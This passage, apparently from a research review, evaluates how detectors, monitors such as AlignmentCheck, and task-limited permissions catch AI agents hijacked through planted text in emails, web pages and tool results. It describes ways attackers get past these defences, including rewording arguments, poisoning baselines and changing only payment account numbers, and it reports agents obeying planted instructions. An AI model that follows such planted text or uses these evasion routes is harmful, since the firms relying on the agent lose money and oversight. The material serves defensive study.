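Neither Liu and colleagues nor Advani reports false-positive rates, so the rates given for TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard are estimates from each system's precision and recall. TraceAegis's performance depends heavily on the language model that writes and applies its rules. With the weakest of the five models tested, its estimated false-positive rate for the clinic agent is about 36%.

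Many of the anomalies in these tests are ordinary mistakes. A language model created 836 of Trajectory Guard's cases by inserting one to three wrong steps into a harmless sequence. In one, the agent closes the music app halfway through a request for new releases. Skynet caught all 200 of the sessions in its tests where the agent failed with no attacker involved. A firm may well want to know about such failures, but catching them is weak evidence that a detector can catch hijacks. Skynet caught 74% of the 77 sessions with indirect prompt injection in ATBench, one of the collections that Zhang and colleagues used. That was its lowest rate for any of the eight sources of risk in that collection.

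The harmless sessions and the attacks used to test detectors often come from different datasets. Skynet's harmless sessions come from simulated household, science and shopping tasks, while its attacks come from other collections. Part of what it detects may therefore be the change of dataset, a problem Fomin also found in text classifiers. Dang also took harmless traces from one benchmark and attacks from another. Praetor has only 100 harmless traces, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

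Trajectory Guard's F1 score also falls as sessions get longer, from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with eleven or more, because the 128 numbers representing each sequence can hold only limited detail. Advani found that long valid sequences become harder to rebuild, which makes them look anomalous.

### Asking whether an action serves the request

A detector can also compare an agent's actions with what the user has just asked for, as Lasso Security proposes. Meta's LlamaFirewall does this with a monitor called AlignmentCheck, alongside its Prompt Guard 2 filter. As Abbasi and colleagues describe it, AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's original request and a list of the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action serves a purpose other than the user's. It flags the session if any action does. LlamaFirewall runs this check while the agent works,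 but can also run it on finished traces.

AlignmentCheck needs only a prompt with a few examples, not past sessions, so the building firm could use it on the assistant's first day. It should also allow the plasterer's deposit, because the owner asked for it.

The monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested reads the names and arguments of tool calls but not the tool outputs. This keeps planted text away from the monitor, although the attacker may still influence the arguments. It also prevents the monitor from comparing the account number in a payment with the one on the invoice. If the owner asks the assistant to pay the roofer and it pays the right amount to the wrong account, the call may look exactly like what the owner wanted. In their tests, the monitor ranked hijacked sessions well above harmless ones, but with an open model most of its alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

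### What tool-call content adds

Some organisations may not want a security tool to read the contents of every email and payment. A detector could instead use only metadata, such as which tools the agent called and how long their responses were. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much this would weaken detection. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks tamper with tool inputs, tool outputs, or both. The detectors audit each session after it ends.

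A neural network that reads each session as a graph had an AUROC of 0.64 with metadata alone and 0.92 with embeddings of the arguments and responses. Standard classifiers built from decision trees did better, even though they received only a summary of each session's content and no information about how the calls were connected. The best of them, XGBoost, had an AUROC of 0.975, caught 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of harmless sessions.

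These results are compatible with Praetor's, even though Praetor depends so much on the order of calls. RAS-Eval's attacks mostly change what the calls contain and leave their order alone, whereas many of the attacks in Dang's tests make the agent take extra steps. A detector that checks only the order or only the contents of calls will miss attacks that change only the other.

Zavrak also found that a common way of testing detectors inflates their scores. Developers often divide sessions at random between training and testing, so sessions for the same task end up on both sides. Because each task tends to use its own set of tools, a classifier can learn to recognise the task instead of the attack. When Zavrak kept all the sessions for a task on the same side, the metadata detector's AUROC dropped from 0.90 to 0.64 and the content detector's dropped from 0.99 to 0.89, so content seems to carry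 over better to new tasks.

Small changes are hard to spot even with access to content. In one test run, a graph network caught 87% of attacks that altered both the inputs and outputs of tools, 82% of those that altered only the outputs, and just 37% of those that altered only the inputs. The last group was small, with only 57 attacks. Swapping the account number in an otherwise normal payment is an example of an input-only attack.

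All of RAS-Eval's attacked sessions came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detectors that used content may have learned to recognise that model's writing style rather than signs of an attack. Zavrak checked for this using metadata and found no sign of it, but that check can't rule it out for content.

Skynet caught 83% of ATBench's attacks and had a false-positive rate of 0.9%, but Zhang and colleagues measured that rate on harmless sessions from elsewhere. The rate might be higher on ATBench's own harmless sessions, since Zavrak's standard classifiers flagged 21–31% of them while catching 60–65% of the attacks. Skynet works differently from those classifiers, though, so it might still flag fewer of these sessions than they did.

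### The 66.7% false-positive rate

Zavrak cites an earlier detector with a false-positive rate of 66.7%, which would make it useless in practice. Del Rosario (2025) does report this figure in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, but from a test on only 30 traces, 15 of them harmless. The detector labelled ten of the harmless traces malicious and the other five suspicious, so it didn't clear any of them. With so few traces, the true rate at which it labels harmless traces malicious could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%.

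The detector also labelled nine of the 15 attacks malicious and six suspicious. If a firm treated "suspicious" as an alarm, the detector would have flagged all 30 traces, and its alarms would not have helped the firm tell the attacks from the other traces.

This detector is a language model with eight billion parameters, which Del Rosario fine-tuned on 80,851 examples, although Zavrak lists it as a set of decision-tree classifiers. Del Rosario estimates that about 90% of the examples concerned attacks, and the model seems to have learned that any series of steps is a threat. When an agent queried a database, produced a PDF and emailed the report, the model labelled this as data theft. It also labelled routine software testing and deployment as an attempt to gain extra privileges. The model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, but this knowledge of attacks did not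 help it recognise ordinary work.

The 66.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well detectors such as Praetor and Skynet perform, since they learn from harmless sessions. It is better evidence that a detector needs many harmless examples.

### Can a baseline catch attacks that nobody has seen before?

A baseline needs no examples of attacks, so vendors argue that it can catch new ones. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument for Skynet, which caught 89% of the anomalies it was tested on without training on any of them. This works in general only if harmless sessions resemble one another and attacks look different.

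Harmless sessions may be fairly uniform when an agent has a narrow job. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a single automaton that fitted the traces of four language models on the same benchmark. This suggests that an agent's tools, tasks and prompts shape its behaviour more than the choice of model does. A perfect fit alone does not make an automaton a useful detector, because one that allowed every sequence would also fit perfectly.

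Agents with broader jobs vary more in their behaviour, which is why Skynet needs its 150 clusters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a single profile of normal behaviour, the detection rate fell from 95% to 66% at the same false-alarm rate. A baseline has to permit more when the work is varied, which leaves more room for attacks. Praetor held attack success to 2.2% on its three agents with fixed workflows, but the rate was 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research assistant.

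An agent's normal work also changes over time. When Dang replaced a fifth of an agent's tools without updating the baseline, Praetor caused 24% of harmless tasks to fail. Adding 350 new sequences that a person had approved reduced this to 3.8%, but would take an analyst an estimated nine hours, or slightly less. Updating the baseline automatically would save that time, but an attacker could then feed the agent slightly odd tasks until they became part of the baseline. Dang also recommends collecting the original traces in a closed test environment so that attackers can't influence them.

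An attack can look like ordinary work, which is a harder problem for the vendors' argument. Many office workers query a database and email the results, and a hijacked agent might steal data the same way. Liu and colleagues show that reading the content can help. With one language model, TraceAegis caught 148 of the 150 clinic sessions in which the sequence of actions was familiar but the details were wrong. That test suits a rule-based detector because the past traces tie each symptom to a department, which makes a mismatch easy to see. Business payments have fewer fixed relationships of this kind, although the link between a supplier and its account number is one.

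Attackers can also imitate normal behaviour. Of the eleven evaluations of trace detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Dang's tested attackers who adapt to the defence. An attacker who had seen 90% of Praetor's training traces succeeded only 0.8% of the time, mainly because the arguments still had to fit. The check on free text was weaker, and 18% of 500 arguments reworded with synonyms got past it. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments cut this to 0.4%, but this depends on keeping a complete list of them.

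If the building firm required an exact match on account numbers, it would in effect be using a list of approved accounts. The check would delay the plasterer's deposit until somebody approved the new account.

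## Do behaviour detectors still work when attacks are rare and tools are new?

Developers usually test behaviour detectors on sessions that include many attacks and use tools the detector saw in training, but a working firm has few attacks and keeps adding tools. Abbasi and colleagues found that at a 2% attack rate, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 would raise about twelve false alarms for every true alarm. They also found that detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than guessing on another.

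### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Precision depends on the attack rate *p*, the detection rate *D* and the false-positive rate *F*. Caught attacks make up *pD* of all sessions, and harmless sessions flagged by mistake make up (1 − *p*)*F*. Together these are all the alarms, so:

precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a detection rate of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. If 20 of 1,000 sessions are attacks, it catches 0.771 × 20, or about 15 of them, and misses about five. It also flags 0.192 × 980, or about 188, harmless sessions, so only 7.6% of its alarms are real. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each false alarm, they would take 31 hours to clear.

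Even if this detector caught all 20 attacks, its precision would rise only to 9.6%. For half the alarms to be real, *pD* must equal (1 − *p*)*F*. With a detection rate of 80%, the false-positive rate must therefore be about 1.6% if 2% of sessions are attacks, and 0.08% if one session in a thousand is.

The next table shows the formula's results for this detector, for the stricter threshold in the building firm's earlier example, and for Skynet, using the rates its developers reported.

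| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 50% are attacks | If 10% are | If 2% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 31% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Building firm's example | 80% | 2% | 98% | 82% | 45% | 3.8% |
| Skynet | 89% | 0.9% | 99% | 92% | 67% | 9.0% |

All three detectors look usable in a balanced test, but at one attack per thousand sessions, even Skynet would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one.

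Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about conventional computer networks. In Axelsson's example, a small office's computers produce a million log records a day and two intrusions affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. If a detector catches 70% of the attack records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, 58% of the records it flags belong to attacks. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, at most about 2% do. The anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for this office, although some detectors that look for known attacks came close to what it would need.

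The attack rate in that example is so low partly because Axelsson counted log records. A detector that scores each of an agent's tool calls separately has a similar problem. Suppose 2% of an agent's sessions are hijacked, each session has twenty calls, and each hijacked session contains one malicious call. Then only 0.1% of the calls are malicious.

Axelsson also noted that nobody had run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. A firm's analysts may therefore ignore the 15 real alarms along with the 188 false ones.

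### What standard tests leave out

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Trajectory Guard and Skynet. In test sets that contained both normal and anomalous sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. A detector that flagged every session would have a precision of 86% on the test set with the highest share. None of the evaluations varied the share of attacks, and six included no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

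Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDojo and a newer collection of agent traces, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) describe in *AgentDrift*. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote all 12,536 of its invented sessions, which cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Of these, 4,000 are ordinary harmless work, and 5,536 are successful attacks. In another 1,500, the agent reads planted instructions but refuses to follow them. The last 1,500 are harmless but resemble attacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's *DriftNet* (2026), which presents a detector trained on this data, gives the examples of an email containing a genuine security warning and an audit address within the user's own company.

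The tests covered six kinds of detector:

- A behaviour-only detector uses ten features that do not name any tool, such as the number of calls, the share that send or change something, and the length of the outputs.
- A combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each known tool. This is the one with an AUROC of 0.879.
- A sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the same ten features.
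- A step-embedding detector turns each call and its output into numbers that represent their meaning. Abbasi and colleagues built it from the published description of DriftNet.
- A word-based detector scores the words and word pairs in the whole trace, including any planted text.
- AlignmentCheck is the monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.3 70B and on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

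They trained the first five on AgentDrift and set each threshold at the score that 80% of the training attacks exceeded. AlignmentCheck needed no training and used its own rule for flagging sessions.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.482 |
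| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.473 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.513 |
| Step-embedding | 0.998 | 79.6% | 0.1% | about 90% | 0.481 |
| Word-based | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama) | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.930 |
| AlignmentCheck (Claude) | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.934 |

The middle three columns are for AgentDrift. The step-embedding detector's precision is an estimate from its other two rates.

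Precision also depends on the threshold. At a 2% attack rate, precision averaged over all thresholds is 23% for the combined detector and 38% for the sequence detector. The average weights each threshold by the number of attacks it catches that the next higher threshold misses.

### Harmless sessions that resemble attacks

The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's ordinary sessions but 38.7% of the harmless ones that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. The 7.6% figure comes from a mixture in which 27% of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

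The building firm's deposit to the plasterer is a session of this kind, because it's a large first payment to a new account. A firm that often hires new contractors would get more false alarms than one that pays the same suppliers every month, even with the same detector and the same number of attacks.

Some of these cases are difficult for language models too. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used one to screen their sessions for labelling errors, but it misjudged harmless sessions that resembled attacks, so they also checked 1,200 sessions by hand.

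Sessions in which the agent resisted an attack are harder to classify. The combined detector flagged 21.8% of them. These are false alarms if the firm wants to know only about successful hijacks, but they might be useful if it wants to block the sender. Abbasi and colleagues left these sessions out of the precision figures.

The detection rate also varies between kinds of attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple detector that used only surface features. It caught 88% of the attacks in which every later step served the attacker, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent complied for one or two steps and then returned to its task. It caught 23.1% of those in which the agent kept working for a while before acting on the planted instruction. A hijack that diverts one payment and then lets the assistant return to its work resembles the cases this detector usually missed.

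### Why new tools reverse the rankings

Firms often change the tools their agents use. If the building firm switched to new accounting software, for example, its agent would call a payment tool whose name was not in the detector's training data. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors, then hid the names of a growing share of AgentDrift's 103 tools from them.

When every tool was known, the sequence detector ranked sessions best, followed by the combined detector and then the behaviour-only one. When about half the tool calls used unknown tools, the combined detector no longer beat the behaviour-only detector, and the sequence detector did worse than the combined one. With no known tools, the original order was reversed. The behaviour-only detector still had an AUROC of 0.830 because it never used tool names, while the combined detector had fallen to 0.787 and the sequence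 detector to 0.674.

The reversal happened because the models had not learned to handle the inputs that unknown tools produce. When every tool is unknown, all of the combined detector's tool counts are zero, which was rare in training. The detector treats the zeros as a sign of an attack and adds the same amount to every session's score. This doesn't change how the sessions rank against each other, so the ranking depends entirely on the ten behavioural features. The combined detector had learned its weights for those features with the tool counts also available, so it used them less well than the behaviour-only detector, which had learned to use them alone.

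The sequence detector represents each tool by a list of numbers that it learns during training. It has a spare list for unknown tools, but the training data contained no unknown tools, so the detector never learned useful values for that list. Harmless sessions full of unknown tools then scored much higher than the harmless sessions in training.

False alarms also increased. When no tools were known, the combined detector flagged 65.7% of harmless sessions, up from 19.2%, and the sequence detector flagged 73.7%, up from 4.5%. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector would raise 722 false alarms per 1,000 sessions.

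Abbasi and colleagues fixed much of this by replacing a fifth of the tool names in the training data with the "unknown" marker, so that the sequence detector learned to handle it. The detector's false-positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7% however many tools they hid, and the change did not worsen its performance when every tool was known. Its AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794, still below the behaviour-only detector's 0.830.

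New tasks alone reduced detection performance only slightly. Zavrak found a large drop on new test tasks, but in that study each task tended to have its own tools, whereas all AgentDrift tasks in the same domain share one set of tools.

Moving to a new domain caused a separate problem with thresholds. The step-embedding detector reads a new tool's name as ordinary text, so a new tool doesn't give it an untrained input. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it on four domains at a time and tested it on the fifth, it still ranked sessions well, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.959, but its scores shifted and the old threshold no longer fit. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in medicine, coding and web browsing, while its detection rate fell to 34.5% in banking and 62% in email.

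*Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a more extreme case with a detector that measured how far a language model's responses differed from normal ones. Its AUROC was 0.82 on test data, but its false-positive rate reached 92% when the inputs were as varied as real ones. Comparing each response only with normal responses to the same test prompt reduced the rate to 30%, and the detector still caught all the strong attacks.

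A firm could reset its threshold using its own sessions, even without knowing which ones are attacks. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain, choosing a threshold that restored the original share of alarms. The combined detector's average false-positive rate fell to between 22% and 31%. But at a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. Resetting the threshold can make the number of alarms manageable, but it doesn't improve how the detector ranks sessions.

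These results probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary software changes, because AgentDrift's domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one of AgentDojo's four settings at a time, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour-only one.

### Why training on one benchmark fails on another

Abbasi and colleagues next tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on recorded AgentDojo sessions from five language models, 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift.

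All five trained detectors, including the two that had been almost perfect on AgentDrift, had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. At its original threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its alarms didn't help tell the two apart.

The same kinds of detector could pick out AgentDojo's hijacks when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, with AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996. The detectors trained on AgentDrift had evidently learned something that did not apply to AgentDojo.

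This is partly because AgentDrift's generator worded each category differently. The word-based detector relied heavily on "2026", which has nothing to do with whether an agent is under attack but appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions used for training and fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. Removing digits hardly changed the score, so many other words must have provided similar clues.

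AgentDojo has a different shortcut, which is the fixed wording of its attacks. One of five attack phrases appears in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a rule that searched only for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. The same phrases also appear in 94.7% of the sessions in which the attack failed, so the rule detects planted text rather than hijacking. Attackers can also influence some of the cues that trace detectors use.

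The benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks, models and definitions of a successful attack, so the study can't show which difference hurt the detectors most. It is still strong evidence against relying on a single benchmark, because the detectors that did best on AgentDrift, which would have been a natural choice for a buyer, were useless on AgentDojo.

### AlignmentCheck on both benchmarks

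AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. It checks whether an action serves the user's request, a test that makes sense for any tool, but it depends on informative tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every name in AgentDrift, the Llama version's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

The detector would still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. On AgentDojo, the Llama version flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, while the Claude version flagged 88.3% and 3.8%. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were attacks (a 2% rate), both versions would catch about 18 of them, but the Llama version would also raise about 170 false alarms and the Claude version about 37. Their precision would be 9.6% and 32%, respectively.

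Because there were only 392 harmless sessions, Claude's true precision could be anywhere from 20% to 59%. Claude also refused to assess some steps, and the monitor counts a refusal as an alarm. Excluding refusals reduced the false-positive rate to 2.8%.

The choice of model made less difference on AgentDrift, where precision was 7.3% with Llama and 5.4% with Claude. Llama may have had an advantage there because a model from the same family wrote the sessions. Meta tested AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so AlignmentCheck may do better on that benchmark than on unfamiliar data.

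AlignmentCheck was also fairly good at ignoring attacks that failed. The Llama version flagged 21.2% of 4,987 unsuccessful AgentDojo attacks and the Claude version flagged 6.3%, compared with 30.8% for a word-based detector trained on AgentDojo.

Abbasi and colleagues scored each session after it had finished, so their detection rates do not measure how many payments a detector could have stopped. They tested simple detectors, one rebuilt version of a published design, and AlignmentCheck without the rest of LlamaFirewall, so a commercial product could do better or worse. None of the attackers in these tests tried to avoid detection.

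### How common are attacks in real traffic?

The 2% attack rate is an assumption. Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision for rates from 1% to 10%, and stopped at 1% because they had too few test sessions to go lower. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical behaviour, assumed 8%, using the share of user requests that are malicious as a proxy. Even at that higher rate, none of its monitors met the paper's lenient standard of missing at most 25% of cases with at least 70% precision.

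Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) shows that the security company's detections of long malicious prompts in real use rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point treats this as a sign that indirect prompt injection is becoming a practical threat, because long prompts often contain web pages, documents or tool outputs.

But a count of detections is not a count of attacks. If a detector flags a share *q* of all prompts, that share includes both caught attacks and false alarms, so *q* = *pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Rearranging gives the attack rate:

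*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

If a detector flags 1% of prompts and catches 80% of attacks, the attack rate depends on how often it raises false alarms. The attack rate is 1.25% if the detector has no false positives, about 0.6% if its false-positive rate is 0.5%, and possibly zero if its false-positive rate is 1%. Check Point doesn't report its detector's error rates or the number of prompts behind its figure, so readers can't do this calculation for its data.

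It is also unclear how much of the fivefold rise reflects more attacks and how much reflects more false alarms. Check Point Research notes that prompts grew to include more outside content as organisations adopted agents. That content may have brought more planted instructions, but it would also have brought more harmless records and documents, which some filters often flag by mistake.

Surveys of the public web have the same problem, but they checked their findings. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages for common injection phrases. Most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to sort the matches and had people review the results. Most of the real injections were pranks, advice to AI systems, attempts to promote a business or attempts to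 keep AI systems away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not report how many pages were in it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) reports counts from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases. The search found 27,860 matches, and the researchers confirmed 12,075 of them (43%) as injections, on 9,676 pages. That is about eight pages per million addresses, although a search for known phrases will miss injections with unusual wording.

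Few of those injections would hijack an agent. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, based on the full collection, which included results from two other search services. Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections found in the main search. When Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages with such injections to summarise, the models followed the planted instructions at most 8% of the time when they received plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page's structure was intact.

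An agent that read twenty random web pages per session would meet one of these injections in about one session in 6,000. Even if every injection it met led to a hijack, under 2% of the alerts from a detector with Skynet's reported error rates would be correct. But the building firm's assistant does not read pages at random, and an attacker who knows that it makes payments can email it directly. Web surveys don't measure how often that happens.

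The firm can measure precision by investigating its own alarms, even if it doesn't know the attack rate. If two of the first hundred alarms are real attacks, precision is about 2%. To estimate how many attacks the detector misses, the firm would also have to check sessions that raised no alarm, and when attacks are rare it might need to read thousands to find one missed attack.

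## Can permissions limited to the task contain a hijacked agent?

In tests, permissions limited to the task blocked nearly every action that the task didn't call for. They work even if nobody notices the hijack, so they avoid the many false alarms that detectors produce when attacks are rare. But they don't stop an attack that misuses a tool the task needs, and some of the strictest systems left agents unable to finish most of their ordinary work.

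### How the check works

Organisations usually give an agent enough access for every job it might do, which is more than any one job requires. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may both read and export records. If a user asks only for a summary of recent records, the agent has no need to export anything, but its credential still allows it. Checking each call against the current request closes this gap in four steps:

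1. Before the agent reads any outside text, software derives a policy from the user's request. For "Pay the roofer's invoice that came this morning", the policy might let the building firm's assistant search today's mail from the roofer, read the roofer's supplier record and make one payment to the roofer.
2. The software intercepts each tool call before the tool receives it.
3. Ordinary code compares the call with the policy. It looks at the action (a payment), the resource (the firm's current account) and the arguments (the payee and the amount).
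4. The code allows the call, denies it or asks a person. After a denial, the agent usually gets an error message and can carry on with the task.

Zhu and Wang's version derives the policy only from the user's own message, so an email or attachment can't add permissions. The policy can narrow what the administrator has allowed but never widen it. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the code rejects an entry of 2,350. If the user wants to see duplicate records and then delete one, the software first grants permission to read, and adds permission to delete only after the user has picked a record.

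The comparison in step 3 is reliable because it uses fixed rules, but a badly written policy will still let harmful calls through. In 306 trials with language models, Zhu and Wang recorded no completed unsafe actions, but unsafe requests reached a draft awaiting review at rates of 9% to 27%, mainly because the policies were not precise enough. Writing the policies more strictly eliminated these drafts, but the agents then completed far fewer tasks.

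### Permissions written by people

Hagverdiyev (2026) tested the check in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, using permissions written by hand for each task. The model read the planted text and chose its next request once. The software then submitted that identical request under four sets of permissions, resetting the simulated files, calendars, mailboxes and payments each time. Using the same request matters because a model's choices vary from run to run. If the agent ran separately under each set, it might try to delete a file in one run and only read it in another, and the difference in harm would then have nothing to do with the permissions.

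One of the four sets was a broad bearer token that didn't limit actions or resources. The other three limited both, and one of them also required proof of holding a secret key, which protects against token theft. Five small models, with three to eight billion parameters, went through 128 attack scenarios ten times each.

The models made 2,054 requests that fell outside the task, about a third of their valid decisions. Under broad permissions, 1,649 of these requests went through, and the rest failed for other reasons. Hagverdiyev counts the requests that went through as harm. None went through under any of the three limited permission sets. The limits also didn't block any of the 2,463 tool requests that the task allowed.

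Hagverdiyev points out that zero is the expected result when the check works. The experiment is more useful for separating whether the planted text fools the model from whether the resulting request causes harm, which most tests combine. Permissions prevented the harm but did not affect whether the model was fooled.

The absence of wrongful denials is weaker evidence about real use, because the researcher knew exactly what each scenario required, while an administrator setting up a working agent has to guess. The main experiment recorded only whether the agent's next move after a denial was safe, which it was in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. It didn't measure whether the agents finished their tasks.

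Permissions that list actions and resources also don't account for what the agent has already done. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot runs, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and the permissions allowed both.

### Permissions written by a model

People can't write permissions in advance for every request a user might type. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules from the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against these rules. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

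Limiting permissions to the task is difficult because an agent often learns what the task requires only after starting it. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and to post. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both Alice's request and the planted instruction reach the agent as text returned by a tool.

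Progent doesn't try to tell them apart by reading the text. It checks whether a proposed change to the policy would add permissions. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, the software applies a new policy P′ automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update takes effect without approval only if the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that can settle questions about logical rules, compares the two policies. For instance, when the agent learns the user's Slack name, a rule that restricts posts to that name takes effect at once because it only removes permissions. Permission to email a stranger would be an addition, so it needs approval from a person or from a rule set in advance. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

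*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in tool results may cause Progent's updates to loosen its limits. Progent's revised design addresses this with an approval step, but the approver must still make the difficult decision. If a fraudulent email gave the building firm a new account for the roofer, the request to add a payee would look routine to the owner.

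With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the software approve every added permission, so the approval step can't explain the result. Most of the reduction came from the model's first policy, which was written before the agent had read any outside text and on its own reduced attack success to 2.5%.

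### Limits learned from past sessions

Records of earlier work are a third source of permissions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with limits taken from the request. Most of the team work at the AI search company Perplexity.

A language model first groups past requests by goal, such as paying an invoice or scheduling a meeting. For each group, RATION lists the tools that harmless sessions used. It also records three totals for each session: all tool calls, calls that changed data or contacted an outside party, and tokens. RATION uses these records as a baseline for setting limits, not for raising alarms.

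The threshold for each total is the 95th percentile of past sessions. Suppose the building firm has records of 40 sessions that paid invoices, sorted from the fewest tool calls to the most. If the 38th session made 12 calls, the threshold for tool calls is 12. With fewer than 20 past sessions, the threshold is the highest total so far.

When a new request arrives, a model picks the matching group and extracts any limits that the user stated. Ordinary code then enforces five kinds of limit:

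| Limit | Source | Example | If a call breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | Request | Pay only the roofer | The code blocks it |
| Maximum per action | Request | No more than £200 per transfer | The code blocks it |
| Running total | Request | No more than two emails | The code blocks it |
| Permitted tools | Past sessions | Mail, supplier records and payments | The code blocks it |
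| Usual totals | Past sessions | 12 tool calls | The code holds it and asks the agent to reconsider |

The running totals address a weakness in systems that judge each call separately. Du and colleagues describe a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. A running total could also have stopped the duplicate payment in Hagverdiyev's pilot, if the user had asked for a single payment.

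The limits on usual totals are much less strict. Each time the agent exceeds one, RATION multiplies that limit by 1.5, so the assistant's limit of 12 calls would become 18 and then 27. This keeps RATION from repeatedly interrupting a long, legitimate task, but a hijacked agent that kept going could eventually get past the limit.

RATION is also least strict with requests that fit none of the groups, permitting every tool and using the highest thresholds of any group. If the model twice fails to return the user's limits in a usable form, the session goes ahead without those limits.

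### What strict limits cost

The AgentDojo benchmark can make strict defences look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it works. For example, to pay a bill stored in a file, the agent reads the file and sends the money, and software can predict both tool calls from the request. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore has little effect on how many AgentDojo tasks the agent completes.

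Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test agents on less predictable work. It has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases involving shopping, GitHub and everyday jobs. In every task, the agent has to adapt its plan and follow at least one harmless instruction from a third party, such as a login request on a checkout page. The tasks average 7.1 steps, with 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

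Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on AgentDyn, AgentDojo and DTap. DTap is a newer benchmark covering 14 kinds of work, including finance, medicine and coding. An automated attacker wrote its attacks, whereas AgentDojo uses fixed templates.

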